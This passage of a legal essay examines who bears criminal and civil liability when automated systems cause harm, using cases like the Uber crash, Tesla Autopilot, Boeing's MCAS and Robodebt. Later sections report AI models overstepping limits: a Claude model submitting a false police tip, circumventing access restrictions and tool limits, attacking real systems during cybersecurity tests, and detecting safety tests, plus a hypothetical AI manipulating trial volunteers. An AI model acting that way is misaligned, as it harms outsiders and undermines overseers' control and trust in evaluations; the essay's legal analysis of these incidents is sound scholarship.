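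This case looks the most like a moral crumple zone, but Vasquez did have some control. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in her position could be expected to respond instantly. But the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least soften the impact. It is therefore hard to call the blame on Vasquez misplaced, but it was arguably incomplete, because Uber had given one person a task that people do badly, removed the colleague who might have helped, and seldom checked how she was doing.

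Uber's later changes support this argument. It put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and allowed Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own system. Uber said its revised software would have braked for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reported. These changes show that Uber could reduce the risk without asking operators to be more alert, though they don't prove that not making them earlier was criminal.

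### Two drivers and one Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and stay ready to take over. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda, killing the two people inside. Autopilot did not stop for traffic lights at the time. Prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Riad pleaded no contest and in 2023 received two years' probation.

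Another crash that year led to a civil case against Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving Autopilot, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's share of the compensation was $43 million, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, which implies total compensation of about $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so the company owed $243 million in all, although jurors thought the driver was twice as much at fault.

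Tesla's lawyers accused the plaintiffs of "blaming the car when the driver – from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility". They also pointed out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. This was their best argument, because a driver who presses the accelerator without looking can cause a crash in any car.

The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much and had let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged the footage. The video makes it awkward for the company to rely on the driver's attention as the main safeguard, but it doesn't show what McGee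 believed.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case was still pending in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups have urged that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, contends that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to punish. If the judges accept only WLF's argument, Tesla would still have to pay its share of the compensation.

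A change in the law could also help Tesla, though probably too late for this case. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reported that the bill died in committee in March 2026, but that the state attorney general's office had since made overlapping arguments to the Eleventh Circuit.

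### Boeing's software and its technical pilot

Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. This contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people.

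Some of the early blame fell on the pilots, the people closest to the system. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases crews had not completely followed the company's procedures. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of the first plane could not read about the program that was pushing the nose down. The pilots fit Elish's description better than Vasquez does, although no prosecutor or court held them responsible.

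In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the US aviation regulator about MCAS, but not with causing the deaths. On the same day, they agreed to drop the charge later if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of the money was for airlines that had bought the planes, and the criminal fine was only about $244 million.

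Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots, who advised on manuals and training, had deceived the regulator. The agreement also stated that senior managers had not facilitated the misconduct. Prosecutors then charged one of the two, Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's former chief technical pilot. Their best-known evidence was a message Forkner sent a colleague in 2016, describing MCAS's behaviour in a simulator and saying he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

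The word "unknowingly" helped the defence, because fraud requires an intent to deceive. Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him in less than two hours. He was the only person the United States prosecuted over the crashes. Forkner had not designed the software, approved its reliance on a single sensor or set the plane's budget, so convicting him would not have held anyone responsible for those decisions.

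Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019. In 2022, he and Boeing settled civil claims by the US securities regulator that they had misled investors about the plane's safety. He paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million, and neither admitted wrongdoing.

Boeing came close to a conviction in 2024, when prosecutors decided it had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to improve its compliance programme and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because of how an independent monitor would be chosen. In May 2025, under a new administration, the U.S. Department of Justice made a different agreement with Boeing and asked him to dismiss the charge. Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant, Associated Press (2025) reported.

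O'Connor granted the request that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, but he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The victims' families appealed. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled that the government had not violated their rights and left the dismissal in place. Chiem (2026), in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, reports that in April the families asked all the court's judges to review that decision.

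Boeing has therefore avoided a conviction for conduct it admitted, while PG&E pleaded guilty over the Camp Fire. This difference is weak evidence of which company behaved worse, because prosecutors handled the cases differently. Butte County's prosecutors did not offer to reduce the charges against PG&E, whereas federal prosecutors twice preferred an agreement with Boeing that brought in more money than the fine alone.

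### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme is the only one of the five cases in which an inquiry publicly blamed people at the top. From 2015 to 2019, a computer system averaged welfare recipients' annual income in tax records across 26 fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported earning. If the average was higher and the recipient did not prove it wrong, the system could calculate a debt and send a notice without an official checking it.

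Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year, her pay comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as though she had earned that amount while on benefits and might demand the benefits back, even though she had reported everything correctly.

Averaging does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, which is what the law required. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that the plan would not be lawful without new legislation. The government went ahead anyway and conceded the point in court only in 2019. A federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found in 2021 that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of this. The government refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation,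 then agreed in 2025 to pay A$475 million more.

Elish's idea needs some adjustment here because Robodebt had no operator, and the nearest humans were also the victims. The savings came largely from removing the staff who used to check each case. Recipients had to do that work instead, finding old payslips to prove the system wrong, and those who failed were treated as having taken too much money. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) describes a Melbourne mother, Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

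A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who started the scheme and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the plan no longer needed new legislation. Morrison rejected this finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In 2024 the public service's own inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached its code of conduct a total of 97 times.

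The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In June 2024, that body refused to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily, *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals*, 2024). It reversed this decision in 2025, after its independent inspector criticised its head for not fully stepping aside despite his connection to one of the six.

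In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, according to Information Age. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of complaints about the scheme, according to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, a member of parliament.

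The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. This does not necessarily contradict the Royal Commission, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. The anti-corruption commission decided not to refer Withnell or Wilson for criminal charges.

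Both findings concern what officials told other people about Robodebt. Demanding money on the basis of averages was unlawful and did far more harm, but it led to no corruption finding by itself. The charge in the Boeing prosecution was likewise for deceiving a regulator, not for designing a dangerous program. A lie has an identifiable author and often leaves written evidence, while many people may contribute to a bad design without any of them intending harm.

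### When does the nearest person take the blame?

In these cases, the nearest person was convicted only when the law or an employer had made that person responsible for watching the machine. Uber paid Vasquez to monitor the road, and California law treated Riad as the driver, so prosecutors could point to a clear duty that each had failed to perform. Nobody had to approve each operation of a recloser, so investigators of the fires had to ask who had decided to leave it on. Removing the human supervisor can make it easier to see that a company's policy caused the harm, but it also removes someone who might have prevented it.

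The evidence against the nearest person is also often stronger. A camera in the Uber car recorded where Vasquez was looking throughout the trip. It would have been harder to prove that removing the second operator caused Herzberg's death, and the managers who made that decision could say they had expected the remaining operator to pay attention. Prosecutors in the Camp Fire case had a similar problem with managers who had cut inspections.

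Who was blamed also depended on the kind of proceeding. Riad and McGee were both using Autopilot in a Model S that went through an intersection without stopping. The criminal court in Riad's case was judging only him, and Tesla's failings could at most reduce his blame. The Florida jury could divide the fault between McGee and Tesla by percentage. A jury in a similar lawsuit over the Tempe crash might have divided it between Vasquez and Uber, but Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury did.

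Both convictions ended in probation, but two cases are too few to establish a general pattern. The sentences may reflect a view among prosecutors and judges that the drivers were only partly to blame, but both followed pleas, and first offenders often receive probation. A criminal record and years of waiting for trial are still serious punishments. Vasquez waited more than five years after the crash for her case to end, and Uber sold its self-driving unit during that time, in 2020.

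## Can a company be guilty of what its software did?

A company can already be guilty of a crime involving its software if an employee had the state of mind the crime requires, or if the crime requires only extreme carelessness. Crimes that require knowledge or intent are harder to prove because, under respondeat superior, prosecutors need an employee whose act and state of mind count as the company's. When software acts without a person approving each step, there may be no such employee.

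A false tip submitted through a Philadelphia police website shows why this question is difficult. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

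In Pennsylvania, it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. A person who typed that message would probably have been guilty. But no one at Anthropic typed it, and nothing made public suggests that anyone there asked for it or knew about it at the time. Prosecutors would have had an act that looked like a crime, but no person with the state of mind the crime requires. Under the Justice Department's current policy, federal prosecutors would not normally charge a company in this position, because they could not charge an individual.

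Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, expects this problem to grow as software takes over decisions about loans, prices and share trading. He warns in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that automation will "increasingly immunize corporations from most civil and criminal liability" if the law keeps equating a company's misconduct with its employees'. "Most" is too strong, because a negligence claim does not require a guilty mind and a Californian utility must pay for burned houses even if it did nothing wrong. The danger is greatest for offences such as fraud, which a company cannot commit through carelessness.

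### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers have debated a broader version of this problem for two decades. Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, including the ability to predict what it will do. A manufacturer may lose that control over a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. The paper concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

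Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, its commander could not control the choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

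Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the gap does not exist, because holding someone responsible covers several practices that people can adapt to new technology. For example, a father whose toddler breaks a neighbour's window could not have predicted it, but the neighbour can still expect him to explain, apologise and pay for the glass. Similarly, a company can owe an explanation and a repair when its software does something unexpected.

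Tigard's reply works well for compensation but less well for punishment, since nobody would send the father to prison for the window. A better reply to Matthias is that people can often foresee a type of harm without foreseeing the particular event. A haulage firm that makes its drivers work 20-hour shifts can know that a crash is likely without knowing which driver will crash. Anthropic may not have foreseen a false murder tip, but it could arguably have foreseen that a model carrying out tasks it had invented on real websites would sometimes submit a form it shouldn't.

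Making the AI a legal person would not solve the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that the law has long treated some nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. These legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". A court could convict an AI agent, but it would still need to find someone to pay the fine or change how the agent works.

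### Treating software as an employee

Diamantis proposes widening the list of those who can act for a company. In *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), he calls an algorithm "employed" if a corporation substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. If the algorithm then caused harm, the corporation would be liable as if a human employee had caused it. Existing law holds employers liable for harm their workers cause for similar reasons, so courts would not need a completely new doctrine.

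The Philadelphia tip fits this test easily, since Anthropic both built the model and ran it for its own purposes. Other cases would be harder. Suppose a bank uses an AI company's model to answer customers, and the model lies to one of them about a fee. The AI company controlled the training, the bank wrote the instructions, and both made money. The test could make both of them employers, and a court would then have to divide the liability between them.

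It is also unclear what state of mind a court should attribute to the software. If the court asks what a human employee who wrote the Philadelphia message would have known, Anthropic would be guilty of knowingly deceiving the police. The public would take that conviction to mean that someone lied, when the company at most let a model submit forms on real websites without adequate checks.

Diamantis, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, applies a philosophical theory of mind to corporations. Under this theory, a mind includes any system that helps enough with thinking, so a person's mind can extend to an address file or a calculator. A corporation's mind would include the algorithms it uses to remember things and make decisions. This could help show that a company knew a fact stored in its database, even if no employee remembers it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to turn the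 idea into measurements of what a company knows, which auditors and courts could check.

But a company's software can store a fact without anybody having a realistic chance to act on it. The theory needs a rule for when stored information becomes knowledge, or a company would count as knowing everything on its servers. Diamantis himself criticizes the available ways to hold companies liable for AI as they are for their employees. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023), he finds that most existing models fail the criteria he sets out, which include good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and explainability.

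### Judging the company by a standard of care

The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that today's AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention might leave their use unpunished. They propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable actor would have done and do not require proof of a state of mind. Responsibility would fall on the people and organisations that design and use the programs, not on the programs themselves.

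Suppose a newspaper's software publishes a false story that a mayor took a bribe, and no editor reads it first. An American public official who sues for libel must show that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The software has no beliefs of the ordinary kind, and the editors didn't know the story existed. Under an objective standard, a court would instead ask whether a reasonable newspaper would have let software publish such an accusation unchecked.

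This works well for compensation, but it can remove a deliberate legal protection. Fraud requires an intent to deceive so that people don't become criminals by making honest mistakes. If carelessness were enough whenever software was involved, a firm with an AI clerk could be convicted for an error that would be no crime if a human clerk had made it. It would be fairer to prosecute the firm for an offence of carelessness, and to create one if none exists.

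*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) disputes the premise that AI conduct can never count as intentional. It cites experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal and developed strategies for reaching it. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person.

Some of Anthropic's own findings support Gervais and Nay's description of the behaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. "Careless" doesn't describe this well, because the software met a barrier and found a way past it. But punishment falls on the company, and the same behaviour could come from a company that had tested for it thoroughly or from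 one that had never looked. Gervais and Nay's approach is therefore more convincing for establishing that a wrongful act took place than for deciding whether a company deserves a conviction.

### Looking only at the human decision

The Camp Fire prosecutors based PG&E's guilt on what its people had done over many years about the hook on tower 27/222. The same approach can apply to software, without a court having to decide what the software intended. The court would ask who chose the software, how they tested it, what they let it do and how they responded to signs of trouble.

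Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, defends a civil version of this approach in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024). He argues that negligence law focuses on the people who create and manage AI systems, whereas many other proposals focus on the technology. A victim would have to show that the developers failed to take a precaution that careful developers would have taken, but would not have to explain how a neural network produced a harmful answer.

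The main objection is that nobody has settled what careful AI development involves. If every company skips the same test, each can argue that it followed normal practice. A court rejected this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court found the owners at fault because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI company could lose for the same reason, but only if the precaution it skipped was about as obvious as a radio.

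This approach can miss a wrong if no human decision was bad enough by itself. A company may divide the work so finely that each person makes a small, reasonable choice, as happened when two PG&E divisions each left the hooks to the other. Prosecutors would then do better to treat the way the company organised the work as the failure, as British law on corporate manslaughter allows.

### California bars one excuse

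California's Assembly Bill 316 rules out the most direct form of the argument that the software was to blame. The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, and the bill became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026.

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but may still raise other defences and offer evidence about causation or whether the harm was foreseeable. The defendant may also argue that somebody else was partly at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

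Those exceptions leave defendants a lot of room. They can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and a good lawyer can often turn the first argument into the second. The permitted argument is about people, though, so a company that makes it has to show what it knew and what testing it did. Baker Botts, a law firm, reasonably describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

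Under the law, a person harmed by an AI product must still prove negligence or some other ground for the claim against the company. The law probably doesn't affect prosecutions, because it is part of the Civil Code and refers to harm to a plaintiff. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the bill's author, describes it as a rule for civil defendants. In a criminal trial, a company could still argue that its software acted alone and that no employee had a guilty mind.

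### A tower at the bottom of the list

Suppose a utility has 10,000 transmission towers and enough crews to climb 2,000 a year. An AI model ranks the towers by risk each January, and the crews climb the top 2,000. The utility trained the model on records of inspections from the ground, where nobody can see whether a hook is worn. The records therefore show few defects on the oldest towers, and the model rates them low-risk. It ranks one tower from 1921 last six years in a row, so nobody climbs it. Then the tower's hook breaks in a gale and starts a fire that kills 12 people.

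Whether the utility is guilty depends heavily on whether anyone tested the model and who saw the results.

| What the utility had done | Recklessly causing a fire | Manslaughter by criminal negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the model on old towers | Weak case | Arguable case |
| Tested it carefully and found no problem | Very weak case | Weak case |
| Received a report that it misjudged old parts, which the head of inspections read and ignored | Strong case | Strong case |
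| Received the same report, which never left the engineering team | Uncertain case | Fairly strong case |

If nobody tested the model, recklessness is harder to prove, because it requires awareness of the risk. The managers can say they trusted the ranking. Prosecutors could reply that everyone knows old metal wears and that the managers knew where the training data came from. Those facts should have made the managers doubt the ranking, but they do not prove that any of them actually did.

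Criminal negligence does not require that proof. A careful utility would at least have sent crews up a sample of low-ranked towers to check the ranking. Failing to do this for six years might be criminally negligent when an equipment failure could destroy a town and kill people.

The utility would have a serious answer if the model had made the grid safer overall. Suppose crews climbing towers in simple rotation would have found 20 dangerous defects a year, and the model helped them find 35. Without the model, more dangerous parts would have stayed in place. But the utility could have kept the model and also made sure that crews climbed the oldest towers. If 1,000 of its towers were very old, it could have reserved 200 climbs a year for them and used the model's ranking for the other 1,800. Crews would then have reached every old tower within five years. To make room, they would have skipped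 the 200 lowest-ranked of the 2,000 towers they would otherwise have climbed each year.

Now suppose an engineer tests the model eight months before the fire. She sends crews up 100 old towers and 100 newer ones, and they find 20 dangerously worn hooks in each group. The model had ranked 18 of the newer towers' 20 worn hooks in its top fifth, but only three of the old towers' 20. In a report to the head of inspections, she says the ranking is unreliable for old parts and recommends that crews climb every old tower. He reads the report and does nothing.

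Prosecutors would no longer need a theory about software, because the head of inspections knew about a substantial risk to life and ignored it, and respondeat superior makes his state of mind the company's. The crews could have climbed all 1,000 old towers in six months, so there was time to find the hook. He might also be charged himself, because he knew of the risk and had the power to act. His best defence would be that he had responded, for example by ordering engineers to retrain the model. If that was a reasonable plan that failed, he was not ignoring the danger.

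The case against the company becomes less certain if the report stays with the engineering team, because the head of inspections did not know about the risk and the engineer who did could not change the inspections. Proving recklessness would then depend on collective knowledge, as it might have with PG&E's 2018 laboratory report. This would weaken the negligence case less, because a careful utility makes sure such a warning reaches whoever sends out the crews.

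Diamantis's theories add little here. Treating the software as an employee would not establish a guilty mind, because a human analyst who honestly ranked the tower last would not have been reckless. Treating it as part of the company's mind could even help the defence argue that the company sincerely believed this was the safest tower on its grid. The decisions of the people who worked with the model are a much better guide to the company's guilt.

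### What does an AI company know?

In a real case against an AI company, the equivalent of the engineer's report could be a test result, a record of an earlier incident or a warning from an outside assessor. AI companies produce many of all three and publish some of them. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that a document existed before the harm, described the relevant danger and reached someone who could act on it.

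Test results can be ambiguous evidence. Nine months before the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 described safety tests of the model, including its behaviour when working autonomously and its tendency to find shortcuts. One set of tests used extreme scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail, murder or frame someone. Anthropic did not report the full results, because the model's output often included statements that it seemed to be in a test. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company wrote that it did not trust the tests "to be representative of behavior in the real extreme situations" they imitated.

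A prosecutor could use that passage to argue that Anthropic knew its tests might not predict what the model would do in the real world. The company could answer that a warning about blackmail tests does not cover web forms. The company has the better argument, because the passage is about as unspecific as the warnings PG&E's executives received about old equipment.

The same passage would weaken a defence based on good results. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company considers this kind of misbehaviour fully removed from its newer models. A clean test result is good evidence of care if the company had reason to trust the test, but much weaker evidence if its own staff had written that the model could detect when they were testing it.

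Anthropic's October incident report lists four kinds of unintended action: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around access restrictions, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

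The October report cannot prove what Anthropic knew in July, but it would matter a great deal in a later case. Suppose in 2027 another Claude model sends the police a false tip, and they arrest an innocent man. Anthropic could not say it had never imagined this. It could say it had acted on the warning, since Fortune reported that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it also restricted some internet access during testing. A jury would have to decide whether those steps were a reasonable response to the danger.

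A warning from an outside assessor is harder to dispute, because the company did not write it and cannot easily claim to have overlooked it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

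The test conditions limit what this proves, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and the protections against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The result is strong evidence that Anthropic knew the danger of running such a test again, but weaker evidence about a customer who uses a protected model to write invoices. It also shows how responsibility can be shared, since a developer could blame the tester for connecting the model to the internet, and the tester could blame the developer for the model's behaviour.

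Follow-up experiments can rule out an innocent explanation. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The misleading instructions do not fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 still attacked the systems when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that they were real. After that result, the company could not reasonably rely on better instructions alone to prevent a repeat.

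The hardest question is whether a company knows what is in records that nobody has read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched transcripts for cybersecurity incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The company found no others as serious as the first four.

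It would be unreasonable to say that Anthropic knew the contents of all 481 million transcripts from the day it stored them. But suppose an AI reviewer marks one transcript as dangerous and nobody reads the alert for three months. No employee knows about the danger, so respondeat superior does not help prosecutors prove that the company knew. They would have a better case for negligence, because the company set up an alert system without assigning anyone to read the alerts.

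### Do written warnings discourage companies from looking?

A company may prefer not to commission a report that could turn an accident into a crime. PG&E's emails, its laboratory reports and the Quanta study it had paid for all became evidence against it. Prosecutors would have had much less evidence against a company that had never examined its hooks.

A test report mainly hurts a company that fails to act on it, so the incentive to avoid testing is weaker than it looks. Suppose a test has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw that would cost $50 million to fix. Running the test makes a company legally safer if it would pay for the repair, but less safe if it wouldn't, because the test could then only turn possible negligence into probable recklessness. The threat of liability therefore discourages testing most at the companies least willing to fix what they find. Their tests would still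 have been useful to other people, because a regulator or customer who saw the results might have stopped using the product.

Ignorance is an unreliable defence. Failing to test can be negligent, and avoiding a test on purpose can count as willful blindness. The purpose is hard to prove, though, because a manager can say that the budget was tight and may believe it.

AI companies have a more sympathetic reason to worry. A search through millions of transcripts will find many minor problems, and no company can fix them all at once. If a problem ranked as minor later kills someone, the company's list of known problems will look damning. Prosecutors and courts should therefore give weight to a reasonable written explanation of why the company dealt with other problems first.

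Anthropic's conduct suggests that fear of liability has not stopped it from looking for failures or publishing what it finds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company says it discloses failures partly to prompt other developers to check. This evidence is limited, because one company's openness shows little about its competitors, and the October incidents did so little damage that disclosing them carried little legal risk. Anthropic was also slow to disclose the Philadelphia case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip.

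American courts usually don't let a victim use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it was negligent, because companies might otherwise delay the repairs. Many courts do not extend this protection to the company's internal investigation of what went wrong. Some companies therefore have lawyers direct their investigations so they can claim legal confidentiality, which can keep the findings from the engineers who need them as well as from a jury.

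Aviation offers a better model. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI companies could waive regulatory penalties for problems they report promptly, before anyone is hurt. A company that reported a danger and then ignored it could still face prosecution if the danger later killed someone.

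## Should AI companies pay for harm without proof of fault?

The case for making an AI company pay without proof of fault is strongest when the company itself is running the model that harms an outsider, and weaker when a customer has decided how to use the model. In the United States, victims generally have to prove negligence or a defective product. California has barred companies from arguing that an AI caused the harm by itself, but victims there still need one of those grounds.

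### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and create large risks for others even when everyone involved is careful. A demolition firm that uses dynamite must pay for a neighbour's broken roof, however carefully it set the charge. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) the same way.

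Weil's main reason is that courts in negligence cases examine only some of a company's decisions. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. He expects courts to treat AI similarly and ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, not whether it should have released the model. A developer that ran them would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

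Weil answers the worry about innovation by arguing that strict liability should slow a release only when the expected harm begins to approach the benefits. Suppose a developer expects to make $300 million from releasing a model. It has taken every standard precaution, but the expected harm to outsiders is still $500 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer would owe nothing, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $200 million, so it would wait for better safeguards. If the expected harm were $100 million, it would release the model under either rule.

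That answer works only if the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits. If the same model also sped up medical research worth $1 billion to patients who never paid for it, society would gain from the model's release, but under strict liability the developer still wouldn't release it. Weil accepts that markets undersupply things with widely shared benefits, such as safety research, and suggests prizes and subsidies for them. Governments could also subsidise socially valuable uses of AI, though they would first have to identify those uses.

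Courts may also doubt that AI is uncommon enough to count as abnormally dangerous. Most American courts have refused to treat power lines as abnormally dangerous, partly because nearly everyone uses electricity. AI companies could make the same argument about chatbots. Weil's best reply is that many people use chatbots but very few companies build frontier models.

California utilities pay for power-line fires under inverse condemnation because they serve the public and can spread the cost. The rule does not depend on how dangerous electricity is. An AI company does not normally damage property through a public improvement, so a court could not simply extend the rule to it. The court would have to adopt a theory like Weil's, or a legislature would have to write a new law.

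### Making companies pay for near misses

Strict liability does little to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company has, because the company can't pay the rest. Weil proposes making the company pay earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The court would award punitive damages for the larger risk on top of compensation for the actual injuries.

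Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the AI's developer wanted this. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage, so Weil regards the case as a warning about the decision to build and use such systems.

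How much a near miss should cost depends on how often near misses happen compared with catastrophes:

Punitive damages per near miss = cost of a catastrophe ÷ number of near misses expected for each catastrophe

For a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion, 1,000 near misses would mean punitive damages of $5 billion each, which a very large company might be able to pay. With only ten near misses, the damages would be $500 billion each, which would bankrupt almost any company. Weil acknowledges this limit and would consider requiring government approval before a release if warnings turn out to be rare.

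The U.S. Supreme Court has made large awards of this kind difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If the injured volunteers received $20 million, the usual ceiling would be less than $200 million, far below $5 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil could reply that courts may consider harm that nearly happened, but most victims of a catastrophe would not be parties to the lawsuit.

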